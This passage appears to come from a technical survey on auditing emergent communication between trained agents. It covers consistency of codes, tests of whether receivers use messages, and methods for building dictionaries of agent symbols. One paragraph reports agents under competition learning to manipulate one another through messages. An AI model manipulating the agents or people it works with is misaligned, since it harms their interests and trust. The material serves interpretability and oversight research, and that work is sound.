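Here X is the input, written as a list of numbers, and its variance Var(X) is the average squared distance from the mean. The left side averages the variance within each message, giving more weight to more common messages. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen inputs is 2 Var(X), so the definition means that two inputs with the same message tend to be closer together than two inputs chosen at random.

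Ben Zion and colleagues then ask whether training favours such codes. In their reconstruction game, the loss is the squared distance between the target and the receiver's guess. For any message, the best guess is the average of all the inputs that share it, and the error that remains is the variance within that message. The best sender therefore minimises

Σ P(*m*) · Var(X | *m*),

which is also the quantity that k-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters, tries to minimise. The researchers prove that every optimal code in this game is semantically consistent, as long as the receiver can compute any function and the sender has at least one consistent code available.

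The discrimination game works differently. With one distractor, an ideal receiver checks which of the two candidates would have made the sender produce the message. If only the target would have, the receiver picks it, and if both would have, it has to guess. The distractor shares the target's message with probability

Σ P(*m*)²,

so the best sender minimises this sum. The formula contains only how often each message occurs, and nothing about the inputs behind it. The sum is smallest when all the messages are equally common. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that any sender that uses its messages equally often can be part of an optimal pair, even if it assigned inputs to messages at random.

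Four objects are enough to show the difference. Each object's first coordinate is its colour (0 for red, 1 for blue) and its second is its shape (0 for circle, 1 for square). The objects are equally common, and the sender has two messages.

| What the code separates | Message 1 | Message 2 | Σ P(*m*)² | Within-message variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | (0,0), (0,1) | (1,0), (1,1) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
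| Shape | (0,0), (1,0) | (0,1), (1,1) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both coordinates equal or both different | (0,0), (1,1) | (0,1), (1,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mean of all four objects is (0.5, 0.5), and each object's squared distance from it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5. Under the colour code, the objects with message 1 have a mean of (0, 0.5), and each object's squared distance from it is only 0.25. Under the third code, both messages have the same mean as the whole set, so the variance stays at 0.5 and the code isn't consistent. For a receiver that has to reconstruct the target, that code is no better than having no message. In the discrimination game, however, all three codes succeed 75% of the time, because the receiver has to guess in only half the rounds and gets half of those right.

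The third code would also mislead an auditor who checked one property at a time. The sender uses message 1 equally often for red and blue objects, and equally often for circles and squares, so the mutual information between the message and either property is 0 bits. Yet the message carries 1 bit about which object the sender saw, as it does in the other codes.

The third code fails the definition, but someone could still write down that message 1 is for red circles and blue squares. That entry predicts every message, so the code has a recoverable meaning. The same is true of one of Ben Zion and colleagues' own counterexamples, which gives each whole number from 1 to 6 the same message as its negative. The messages explain none of the variance, but "the size of the number, ignoring its sign" describes them perfectly.

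Whether a code passes also depends on how the auditor describes the objects. Suppose we replace the shape coordinate with one that is 0 when the original two coordinates are equal and 1 when they differ. Red circles are still (0,0) and red squares (0,1), but blue squares become (1,0) and blue circles (1,1). The third code then has a within-message variance of 0.25, and the shape code is the inconsistent one. This is Goodman's puzzle again, with shape in place of time. An auditor who measures similarity as straight-line distance between chosen coordinates has already decided which properties are natural. Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge that they assume distance tracks meaning, and suggest that for raw pixels it may be better to measure distance between the outputs of a trained vision network.

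### How consistent trained codes are

The theorem about discrimination describes what an optimal code could look like, but trained agents may do better. Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on Shapes, a set of computer-generated pictures of single coloured objects, and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each message had four symbols, drawn from a set of ten. In the discrimination games, the receiver chose among 41 pictures. For the reconstruction agents, the researchers counted the candidate closest to the receiver's reconstructed picture as its choice.

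A message that covers only one picture has no variance whatever it means, so a code with many rare messages automatically looks consistent. To get a baseline that accounts for this, they also shuffled the pictures among the messages, keeping the number of pictures per message fixed.

| Pictures and game | Target found | Distinct messages | Message variance, trained | Message variance, shuffled | Reduction |
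|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 32% | 307 | 1,334 | 2,555 | 48% |
| Shapes, discrimination | 62% | 252 | 2,280 | 2,794 | 18% |
| MNIST, reconstruction | 88% | 2,524 | 372 | 1,030 | 64% |
| MNIST, discrimination | 79% | 402 | 1,226 | 1,785 | 31% |
| MNIST, discrimination against other digits only | 87% | 287 | 1,382 | 1,822 | 24% |

On Shapes, the discrimination agents found the target almost twice as often as the reconstruction agents, but the pictures that shared a message were much less alike. Ranking the two codes by success therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by consistency. Still, a reduction of 18% is well above the zero that the theory allows. The theorem lets the sender assign any input to any message, whereas a real network tends to treat similar pictures alike. The trained discrimination agents also differed from the theory by using fewer distinct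 messages than would have been best for them.

The last row of the table shows that distance can be a misleading measure of meaning. In that game the distractors always showed a different digit from the target, so training rewarded the agents for naming digits. When the researchers grouped the pictures by message and measured purity for digits, this game showed the largest improvement over the shuffled codes, but it had the smallest reduction in variance. If the meaning we care about is the digit, ranking the games by distance gives the wrong order. The researchers computed distance from the output of the same image encoder that fed the sender, so a low variance shows only that the encoder represents pictures with the same message similarly. A person may not find those pictures similar.

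Ben Zion and colleagues also propose a stricter property, spatial meaningfulness, which requires inputs to be alike even when their messages are merely similar. If it held, an auditor could guess the meaning of an unknown message from similar ones. They prove that it holds in reconstruction games if the receiver is accurate enough and doesn't change its output too sharply between similar messages. Their experiments did not settle whether trained agents' messages have this property. When the researchers grouped messages that used the same pair of symbols, variance was only 3% to 9% below the shuffled baseline, and reconstruction did better on Shapes but worse on MNIST. An auditor therefore can't safely assume that two messages that differ in one symbol have related meanings.

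### Why a success score can't fix a dictionary

Relabelling leaves the score unchanged in Lewis's three-state game, and the same holds for every game in which the reward depends only on the object and the receiver's act. Let p(o) be the probability of object o, π(s | o) the probability that the sender sends s for it, ρ(a | s) the probability that the receiver responds with act a, and R(o, a) the reward. The average reward is

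J = Σ p(o) · π(s | o) · ρ(a | s) · R(o, a),

where the sum runs over all objects, signals and acts. Now choose any reshuffling of the signals. The new sender sends the replacement for s wherever the old one sent s, and the new receiver treats the replacement as the old one treated s. Every term in the sum reappears with a different signal attached, so J is exactly the same. The argument doesn't depend on the number of signals, the learning method or how well the agents perform. It also covers activation verbalisers, models that describe another model's activations in ordinary language, if their training rewards only a successful reconstruction.

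An auditor therefore can't work out from a success score which code a pair uses, and agents face the same difficulty with strangers. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, point out that a sender from one relabelled pair and a receiver from another are incompatible, though each does well with its own partner. Cope (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, notes that agents who have never met should not be expected to cooperate well unless they happen to have learned the same code. One of Cope's remedies reshuffles the symbols at random for each training episode. If the reshuffling covers every symbol, a dictionary of single symbols would be useless, because no symbol would keep its meaning between episodes.

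Two agents can even succeed in every round while interpreting the same signals differently. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) put a sender and a receiver in separate rooms. The sender sees red or green, and the receiver opens or closes a switch. Each agent plays both roles. One act is right for each colour, but neither agent knows which, and after each round they learn only whether they succeeded. After 10,000 rounds, the pairs succeeded every time. Yet in just 49% of rounds, the receiver did what the sender would have done on getting that signal. The two agents always agreed on what the signals called for in about 40% of the runs, and never agreed in another 40%.

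For example, suppose agents P and Q should open the switch for red. P sends X for red, and Q opens the switch when it receives X. Q sends Y for red, and P opens the switch when it receives Y. They always succeed, although P would close the switch if it received X, its own signal for red. Each direction has two possible codes, which gives four combinations, and the two directions use the same code in half of them.

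When the researchers added a third agent to trained pairs, the average reward was still only 0.80 out of 1 after 10,000 more rounds. Groups that started with three agents, all of which played one another, reached 0.99, and the receiver did what the sender would have done 98% of the time. A third agent, R, forces agreement because it reads each signal in only one way. If R reads X as red, P and Q must both send X for red to succeed with R. P must then also read X as red when Q sends it, so X means the same thing to P when sending and receiving. If P and Q never play each other, what they send need not match what they understand.

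Relabelling does change the score if some signals take more energy to send than others. Bullard and colleagues describe a robot that communicates by moving to a place on a grid, and each step uses energy. Some of the things it has to communicate, its referents, also come up more often than others. The best code therefore gives the signals that use the least energy to the most common referents. Suppose one referent comes up in 80% of rounds and another in 20%, and the two signals use 0.1 and 0.3 units of energy. The average energy used is 0.14 if the common referent gets the 0.1 signal, and 0.26 if it gets the 0.3 signal. An auditor who knew the frequencies and the energy each signal uses could guess the code, but only if training had found the best one. Bullard and colleagues warn that learning can get trapped in worse codes. Swapping two signals that use the same energy still doesn't change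 the score.

The structure of a language can help in a similar way. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, study translation without parallel texts. For two simplified models of language, they prove upper limits on the error rate that fall as the language becomes more complex and shares more common ground with the translator's. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, consider how to check a whale-to-English translator without reference translations, and suggest that interaction with the whales may be unnecessary if their language is complex enough. These results offer some hope for long, structured messages, but a code with ten equally easy-to-send symbols for ten equally common objects has no such structure to use.

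## Testing whether the receiver uses the message

A dictionary entry such as "A stands for the car" assumes that the receiver does something with A. In a simple referential game, a success rate above chance shows that it does, because only the message can tell the receiver which object is the target. In a situated task, the agents also see the world, move around in it and affect each other directly. They can often do fairly well without communicating, so their messages may look orderly but have no effect. When analysing a language from such a task, Lazaridou and Baroni therefore first ask whether the receiver uses the messages.

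### Signalling and listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, divided communication into positive signalling and positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if its behaviour changes when the message it receives changes. Almost any pair of networks will meet these definitions to some small extent, so it is more useful to measure the degree of each.

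Lowe and colleagues reviewed the measures then in use and found that most covered only signalling. One was speaker consistency, from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018). In its simplest form, it is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. If a robot turns left and right equally often, and always sends X before a left turn and Y before a right turn, its speaker consistency is 1 bit, even if no other robot is switched on.

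Jaques and colleagues also introduced instantaneous coordination, which is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's next action. This does involve the receiver, but it can miss real listening. Suppose a sender truthfully announces whether it will take action 1 or action 2. In half the rounds both agents gain by choosing the same action, and in the other half they gain by choosing different ones. The receiver can see which kind of round it is and always responds correctly. Over 100 rounds, the counts are:

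| Message | Same action pays: receiver takes 1 / 2 | Different action pays: receiver takes 1 / 2 | All rounds: receiver takes 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll take 1" | 25 / 0 | 0 / 25 | 25 / 25 |
| "I'll take 2" | 0 / 25 | 25 / 0 | 25 / 25 |

Within each kind of round, the message determines the receiver's action and the mutual information between the two is 1 bit, but it is 0 when we pool the rounds. Lowe and colleagues make the same point with randomly drawn payoffs.

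The measure can also produce false positives. If both agents see the same scene, the sender's message and the receiver's action may both follow from the scene, so they will be correlated even if the receiver ignores the message. A positive score is therefore not sufficient evidence of listening, although Lowe and colleagues treat it as such. The same problem affects *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper that measures listening by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received.

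### Forcing each message in turn

The remedy is to change the message and leave everything else alone. Lowe and colleagues call their measure the causal influence of communication, and Jaques and colleagues developed a version of it at the same time. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Fix a situation, including everything the receiver sees and remembers.
2. Record the probability that the sender gives to each possible message in that situation.
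3. Feed the receiver each possible message in turn, and record the probability of each of its actions.
4. Average these action probabilities over the messages, using the sender's probabilities as weights.
5. For each message, calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the receiver's action probabilities and that average. Then average the divergences with the same weights.
6. Repeat for many situations and take the mean.

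Suppose a delivery robot is approaching a blind corner, and another robot on the far side sends A or B with equal probability. The first robot brakes with probability 0.9 after A and 0.2 after B, so on average it brakes with probability 0.55. The divergence is

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.45) ≈ 0.42 bits for A, and

0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.55) + 0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.45) ≈ 0.37 bits for B.

The causal influence in this situation is therefore about 0.40 bits. It would be 0 if the robot braked with the same probability after either message.

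The weights in step 2 can give a well-trained pair the same score as a pair with no communication at all. Suppose the sender has learned its code perfectly and always sends A in this situation. A then has a weight of 1, so the average is the response to A and the causal influence is 0, even though replacing A with B would cut the probability of braking from 0.9 to 0.2. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) uses a related measure that gives all replacement messages equal weight. An auditor should do the same, since the aim is to find out what the receiver would do with each message.

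### Messages that nobody needed

Lowe and colleagues tested these measures on matrix games. In each round, two agents see two tables showing what each will earn for every combination of actions. They take turns sending a message, at no penalty, and then act simultaneously. Their interests only partly overlap. The games had two, four or eight actions per agent, with four, six or ten possible messages respectively. The agents learned through REINFORCE.

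The agents didn't learn to communicate when the payoffs were the same in every round, but they seemed to when the researchers drew new payoffs at random for each round. In the 2×2 games, speaker consistency was 0.187 in test rounds, compared with 0.001 for agents that sent random messages. A plot of messages against actions also showed one agent clearly signalling its next move. This result was plausible because random payoffs make the other agent harder to predict, so advance notice of its move should be valuable.

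The researchers then trained the agents again with a scrambled channel. Whatever an agent sent, its partner received a random message instead, throughout training. The messages could not help anyone, but speaker consistency hardly changed:

| Training | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Every message scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
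| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows indicate the cause. Each agent normally had one network whose final hidden layer fed two outputs, one for the action and one for the message. As the network learned to choose good actions, that layer's activations came to differ between rounds that called for different actions. The message output used the same activations, so the messages varied with the action too.

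Suppose the shared layer produces a single number, +2 before the agent takes action 1 and −2 before it takes action 2. An untrained message output multiplies that number by random weights, say 0.7 for symbol X and −0.3 for symbol Y. Before action 1, the scores are 1.4 and −0.6, and softmax gives X a probability of 0.88. Before action 2, the signs reverse and X has a probability of 0.12. If the two actions are equally common, speaker consistency is about 0.47 bits, even though the message output is untrained.

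With separate networks, the agents lost most of this accidental signalling. Lowe and colleagues write that it disappeared completely, but that description fits the 2×2 and 8×8 games better than the 4×4 games, where 0.124 remained. The pattern also held when agents played repeated rounds, remembered the last five and learned with a different algorithm. In the 2×2 version of this setup, speaker consistency was 0.169 with normal messages, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks.

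Causal influence measurements showed that messages had little effect on the receivers' actions. Influence was within 2% of its floor in 89.3% of the 2×2 games, and in 97.9% and 99.9% of the games at the two larger sizes. The algorithm would give a floor of 0, but the published floors are 1.386 for the 2×2 games and 1.792 and 2.303 for the larger games. These are the natural logarithms of 4, the number of messages in the 2×2 games, and of 6 and 10. The calculation seems to have added a constant, so the excess over the floor is the meaningful figure. The average for the 2×2 games was 1.408, an excess of 0.022. If a message completely determined a choice between two equally likely actions, the excess would be 0.693.

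The weighting problem probably doesn't explain these low values in the 2×2 games, where the senders' choice of message was still fairly random, with an entropy of 1.12 out of a possible 1.39. In the 8×8 games the entropy was 0.86 out of a possible 2.30, so the measure may have missed some responses to messages that the senders rarely used.

About one in ten 2×2 games was more than 2% above the floor, so the agents may have listened a little. If so, listening didn't noticeably raise their average reward, which was 1.43 with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones. Classifiers trained to predict an agent's action from what its partner saw were about as accurate without the message, since the payoff tables already contained much the same information.

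Lowe and colleagues expect this failure to occur sometimes when agents use shared layers for messages and actions, which is a common design, but they do not claim that the failure itself is common. A strong correlation between messages and the sender's behaviour is therefore a poor reason for an auditor to start listing what each message means.

### Why blanking the channel is a poor test

A simpler test is to replace every message with zeros after training and see whether the agents do worse. But the receiver may never have seen a row of zeros in training, and neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs, so performance could drop even if the messages contained nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues warn against this test, although their formal definition of positive listening compares the receiver's behaviour after a message and after a row of zeros.

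Cope and Schoots propose a stricter definition based on how many alternative messages would change the receiver's action. If a receiver reacts to silence but treats all the other messages alike, its action depends only on whether a message arrives.

Researchers can avoid the unfamiliar input by training one pair of agents with a channel and another without. Lowe and colleagues treat a higher reward for the pair with the channel as sufficient evidence of communication. Lazaridou and Baroni are more cautious, because a channel also adds capacity to the networks, which may help them learn even if the agents exchange no information. Training with a scrambled channel avoids both problems. The networks stay the same size and receive ordinary messages from the start of training, but the messages carry no information from the sender. If normal training gives a higher reward than scrambled training,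 the difference comes from what the messages contain.

An auditor with access to the weights can also check those connecting the message to the receiver's first layer. If they are all zero, the receiver can't be using the message. Nonzero weights don't show that it is, since in the matrix games the weights for the ignored messages were about as large as the weights for the payoffs.

### Effects that come later

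The basic form of causal influence measures only how a message affects the receiver's next action. Suppose a robot in a long corridor receives a message to take the left tunnel at the end. Its next action is to keep going, whichever tunnel the message names, so the one-step score is 0. The message affects what the robot does only when it reaches the end.

In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) extend the measure to all the messages an agent has received so far. They compare the receiver's action probabilities with those of a version of its network that gets zeros in place of messages. They train this version to predict the real receiver's actions, so the zeros are a familiar input.

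They also tested the effect of messages directly, in a game called Treasure Hunt. Treasure lies at the bottom of one of four tunnels. One agent, the finder, can locate it easily but can't reach it, while the other, the collector, can reach it but has to search. The finder sends one of five symbols at every step. In a typical successful pair, one symbol meant that the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. After the first 100 steps, the researchers replaced all the finder's messages with that symbol and timed how long the collector took to get near the bottom of the tunnel. The average fell from 100.6 steps to 36.1. For the pair with the highest reward, the same test with its own symbol cut the time from 85.4 steps to 41.3.

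This is strong evidence that the collector was listening, because it went where the researchers had predicted. The evidence would be stronger if they had also forced a symbol for a different tunnel and the collector had gone there instead. A constant message is unusual, and the researchers compared it with ordinary messages, which often directed the collector elsewhere. The agents had also received a training bonus for listening. Eccles and colleagues note that most ways of responding to messages make an agent worse at its task, so they meant the bonus only to get communication started.

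When the receiver has a memory, the auditor must restore it to the same state before trying each message. Jaques and colleagues explain that the comparison must keep both what the receiver sees and its internal state fixed, because the internal state carries information from earlier steps. Otherwise, a change in the receiver's behavior that seems to come from the new message might come from an old one.

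### Listening in situated tasks

Agents may listen to messages only occasionally. Jaques and colleagues trained agents to gather apples in two games where they do best by cooperating, and rewarded them for influencing one another through messages. An agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Instantaneous coordination was high in those time steps, but not over the whole game. An auditor who tests a few random time steps could easily conclude, wrongly, that the receiver never listens.

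In *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024) looked for the moments when agents need to coordinate. In their version of Pong, two agents that can't see each other must keep two balls in play. In Collectors, two agents must reach each target before it disappears. The agents don't need to coordinate when one of them can easily handle all the balls or targets.

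During training, the researchers measured saliency, which is the slope of the receiver's output with respect to each part of its input. They counted the time steps at which a message had a high saliency. This takes little computation, and for short messages the count rose along with performance. The count was less reliable for longer messages, because with more inputs, at least one is more likely to have a high saliency by chance. Saliency also measures the effect of a tiny change in a symbol, but a real receiver only gets whole symbols.

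After training, they used a perturbation test, which replaces the message with each possible alternative and records the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence in the receiver's action probabilities. Because it takes the largest value and not a weighted average, it works even if the sender never varies its message. They called a step sensitive if the score was above 0.02, and checked this label by replacing messages with noise at only some steps. The table gives the average number of steps before the agents failed:

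| Game and message length | Normal messages | Noise at insensitive steps | Noise at sensitive steps | Noise throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, one symbol | 844 | 803 | 444 | 460 |
| Pong, three symbols | 876 | 846 | 379 | 437 |
| Collectors, one symbol | 231 | 256 | 47 | 47 |
| Collectors, four symbols | 99 | 85 | 83 | 76 |

In the first three rows, noise at the sensitive steps did about as much damage as noise at every step, while noise at the other steps did little or none. The perturbation test had therefore found the moments when the agents needed to communicate. With four-symbol messages in Collectors, noise did similar damage at both kinds of step, so the test was no longer useful for finding those moments. Those agents also performed much worse even before noise was added.

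Agents can also communicate outside the official channel. In Bouchacourt and Baroni's game, one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools, and they exchange single symbols until one of them picks a tool. Some tools are useful for most fruits, so agents without a working channel or memory chose correctly 84.8% of the time. With a channel, they reached 96.9%. The share of games in which each agent influenced the other at least once rose from 1.4% to 88%.

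When the researchers blocked the channel but gave the agents a memory, success rose from 84.8% to 88.5%. The agents had learned to signal by choosing whether to stop or continue. For example, one agent would continue if its first tool had a round end, and its partner could take this into account. One of Jaques and colleagues' agents moved only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movement that there was an apple out of view. Agents may therefore still be communicating even if an auditor finds no influence in the message channel.

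Recent studies still vary in how they demonstrate listening. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the gain in reward from enabling communication and gives one example in which a blind agent turns towards its prey just after a partner broadcasts the discovery. A single example can't show what the blind agent would have done after a different message. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives better evidence. Its researchers sent trained agents in an empty setting messages that announced prey to the north, south, east or west, and the agents became more likely to move in the direction announced. Because each message had a different effect, the mere arrival of a message can't explain the results. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) adapts the measures of signalling, listening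 and causal influence to language models that exchange internal vectors.

### When listening doesn't help

Jaques and colleagues expected influence through messages to be useful, because a receiver trained only on its own reward can ignore worthless messages. In their experiments, the agents that messages influenced most tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other.

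*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) shows why high influence need not benefit both agents. The sender and receiver each have a target on a circle, a fixed angle apart. The sender sees its own target and sends a message, the receiver picks a point, and each agent's loss is proportional to that point's distance from its own target. If the receiver guessed at random, the point would be 90° from each target on average. With targets 120° or 150° apart and messages that could be any number, the receiver learned to pick a point almost exactly on its own target. That point was usually nearly 120° or 150° from the sender's target, so the sender would have done better by sending random messages. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation rather than communication.

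Following a message can also harm the receiver. In one case from *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026), a language model chose the right weather tool on its own, then switched to a wrong action after another agent's message. This would count as listening under a test of causal influence, so an auditor who wants to know whether messages help must also measure how often the receiver succeeds.

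### A short procedure

An auditor can combine these tests as follows:

1. Save a large sample of situations from normal use, along with the receiver's memory and the message it received. Include difficult moments, when one agent lacks information that the other has.
2. In each situation, run the receiver several times on the original message to see how much its behaviour varies by itself.
3. Restore the situation, force each of the other valid messages in turn, and compare the action probabilities. Give all the messages equal weight, and report the largest effect as well as the average.
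4. If the task has many steps, let some of these runs continue to the end, and record both what the receiver did and whether it succeeded.
5. If retraining is possible, train a second pair with scrambled messages and compare the rewards.

| Outcome | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|
| Messages match the sender's inputs or actions, but forcing other messages changes nothing, even later | The sender signals, but there is no evidence of listening in the situations tested. A dictionary would describe only the sender. |
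| Blanking the message changes behaviour, but swapping valid messages does not | The receiver needs some input in the channel, but there is no evidence that it uses the content. |
| Swapping messages changes behaviour but not success | The receiver listens, but the messages may be irrelevant to the task. |
| Swapping messages changes behaviour, and the original messages give more success than the replacements | The receiver uses the content of the messages to do the task, so it is worth finding out what they mean. |
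| Swapping messages changes behaviour, and the original messages give less success than the replacements | The messages mislead the receiver, or they serve the sender's interests at its expense. |
| Swapping messages changes nothing, but the agents still coordinate in ways that their separate observations can't explain | The agents may be communicating through movement, timing or the number of turns. |

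## Building a dictionary from recorded messages and trying it on the receiver

If swapping messages changes what the receiver does, the auditor can try to work out what each message means. This requires a log that pairs every message with the input the sender had at the time. If the agents take turns, the log should also include the turn number and the earlier messages, because the meaning of a symbol may depend on them. The auditor then lists concepts that the messages might express, such as "red", "square" or "next to the circle", and marks which of them are true of each input. Finally, the auditor works out which symbols go with which concepts and tries the resulting dictionary on the receiver.

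### Scoring one symbol against one concept

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a symbol and a concept occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(s, c) = log₂ [ p(s, c) / (p(s) · p(c)) ].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm from the mutual information formula, taken for a single pair of symbol and meaning. Suppose a log has 100 messages, 25 of them about yellow objects. Symbol 7 occurs in 20 messages, and 18 of those are about yellow objects. We would expect 5 by chance, so the PMI is log₂(0.18/0.05) ≈ 1.85. Symbol 9 occurs in only one message, and that message is about a yellow object. Its PMI is log₂(0.01/0.0025) = 2, so symbol 9 ranks above symbol 7 based on a single message.

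Two variants reduce this problem. One, normalised PMI, divides the score by −log₂ p(s, c), so a pair that always occurs together scores 1 and an unrelated pair scores 0. The other treats "the message contains the symbol" and "the concept is true of the input" as yes-or-no variables and computes their full mutual information, which also counts the messages in which one or both are missing.

| Symbol | Messages containing it | Of those, about yellow objects | PMI | Normalised PMI | Mutual information |
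|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 | 18 | 1.85 | 0.75 | 0.38 bits |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.02 bits |

Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, tried all three scores in a program that builds dictionaries, and mutual information worked best. But no score can separate concepts that always occur together in the log. If all the yellow objects in the log are round and all the round ones are yellow, "yellow" and "round" get the same score for every symbol, and the auditor needs a yellow square or a red circle to tell which one a symbol means.

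### Finding where one word ends

When messages have several symbols, the auditor doesn't know whether the meaning belongs to single symbols, groups of symbols or whole messages. Boldt and Mortensen's program, CSAR, finds the words and their meanings at the same time. It counts how often each string of symbols occurs with each set of concepts, selects the pair with the highest mutual information, deletes that pair wherever it occurs, and repeats.

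In their example, the messages "s", "st" and "ct" stand for a square, a square with a cross, and a circle with a cross. If the program pairs "t" with the cross and deletes both, it is left with "s" for the square twice and "c" for the circle, and these pairings are easy to read. The program never lets a pair's score rise in later rounds, because coincidences among the leftovers could otherwise look like words.

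For agents that played a game with images, the program's entries included 32 for "circle", 7,7 for "not blue" and 6,12,6,12 for "green or yellow". A dictionary of single symbols would have missed the last two. Nobody knows the true words of such a language, so Boldt and Mortensen checked the program on languages they had generated themselves. Most of its errors added a symbol or concept to a correct entry or left one out. It did worst with small logs, overlapping multi-symbol words, and codes whose parts had no separate meanings. They also ran it on human image captions, where it paired "skier" with "person" and "skis", about the closest match available because the list of labels did not include "skier".

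### Scoring a whole dictionary

Other scores describe how well a code as a whole suits a dictionary. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, introduced context independence, which measures whether symbols keep their meanings from one message to the next. Their sender had to tell the receiver what colour of blocks to collect and how many. These were the most common messages of one trained sender:

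| Colour to collect | One block | Two blocks | Three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 7,6 | 7,0 | 7,3 |
| Red | 2,6 | 2,0 | 2,3 |
| Maroon | 4,6 | 4,0 | 4,3 |
| Grey | 5,6 | 5,0 | 1 |
| Blue | 8,6 | 8 | 9 |

For each concept c, the method finds the symbol v that best predicts it, and multiplies two probabilities:

p(v | c) · p(c | v).

The score is the average of these products over all concepts. It reaches 1 only if every concept has its own symbol and the sender always uses it for that concept. Symbol 7 matches yellow perfectly. Symbol 8 always refers to blue, but the sender uses 9 for three blue blocks, so blue lowers the average. The code scored 0.74.

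A code can have low context independence and still be readable. Bogin and colleagues also gave a receiver a sender that used a fixed random string for each task. The receiver learned to do nearly all the tasks that involved only collecting blocks, and an auditor could translate the code perfectly by listing whole messages. Yet the code's context independence was between 0.09 and 0.17 in the settings they measured. The score also depends on the number of symbols and concepts, so comparing two codes by it is fair only if those numbers are the same for both.

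Best matching goes further and produces the dictionary itself. Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, count how often each symbol occurs with each concept. An algorithm then pairs symbols with concepts, using each at most once, so that the pairs cover as many occurrences as possible. Suppose a sender uses one symbol per message, and 100 messages give these counts:

| | Red | Blue |
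|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 28 |
| B | 32 | 4 |

Pairing A with red and B with blue covers 36 + 4 = 40 messages, while the opposite pairing covers 28 + 32 = 60. The algorithm therefore chooses the second pairing, which scores 0.60 and includes the entry "A means blue". But the sender meant red 36 of the 64 times it used A, so that entry is wrong more often than right. The error arises because A is ambiguous and the one-to-one rule still has to match it to a single color. An auditor should therefore read the score alongside the other rates that Carmeli and colleagues report, which cover ambiguous symbols, surplus symbols and concepts with no symbol.

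In a game with 50 concepts, a sender trained with Gumbel-softmax used only 18 symbols when each message had to convey one concept. The agents classified 86% of candidates correctly, but the matching score was 0.38 and 55% of the concepts had no symbol. When the sender's symbols were strings of binary digits, it used 50 of them, accuracy was 92%, and the matching score was 0.73.

Topographic similarity ranked those two codes the other way round, at 0.45 and 0.07. To compute it, the auditor takes every pair of inputs and measures how much the inputs differ and how much their messages differ, usually by counting the symbol changes needed to turn one message into the other. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. It needs no human words, but it assumes that similar inputs ought to get similar messages. Two small codes show the consequence:

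| Object | Code P | Code Q |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1,3 | 1,3 |
| Red square | 1,4 | 2,4 |
| Blue circle | 2,3 | 1,4 |
| Blue square | 2,4 | 2,3 |
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 |

A receiver can identify every object from either code, and an auditor can write down either code in four lines. Code Q even has a symbol for shape, since its messages for circles start with 1 and those for squares start with 2. Swapping 1 and 2 throughout code P leaves every distance unchanged, and therefore the score. Topographic similarity can therefore indicate that a word-by-word dictionary is worth trying, but not what any symbol in it means.

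### When symbols have no fixed meaning

Agents often have little reason to invent reusable words. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, using 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. An answering agent sees an object, and a questioning agent must report two of the object's attributes, such as colour and shape. Only the questioner knows which two. Each agent speaks twice, using one symbol each time.

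With 64 symbols each, the agents succeeded on every training object, but the answerer mostly ignored the questions. It gave each object at least one pair of symbols of its own. For example, both 14,31 and 40,1 meant the filled red triangle. A dictionary of this code lists whole objects, so it has no entry for a new combination of attributes. The agents reported both attributes correctly for only 25.6% of objects left out of training.

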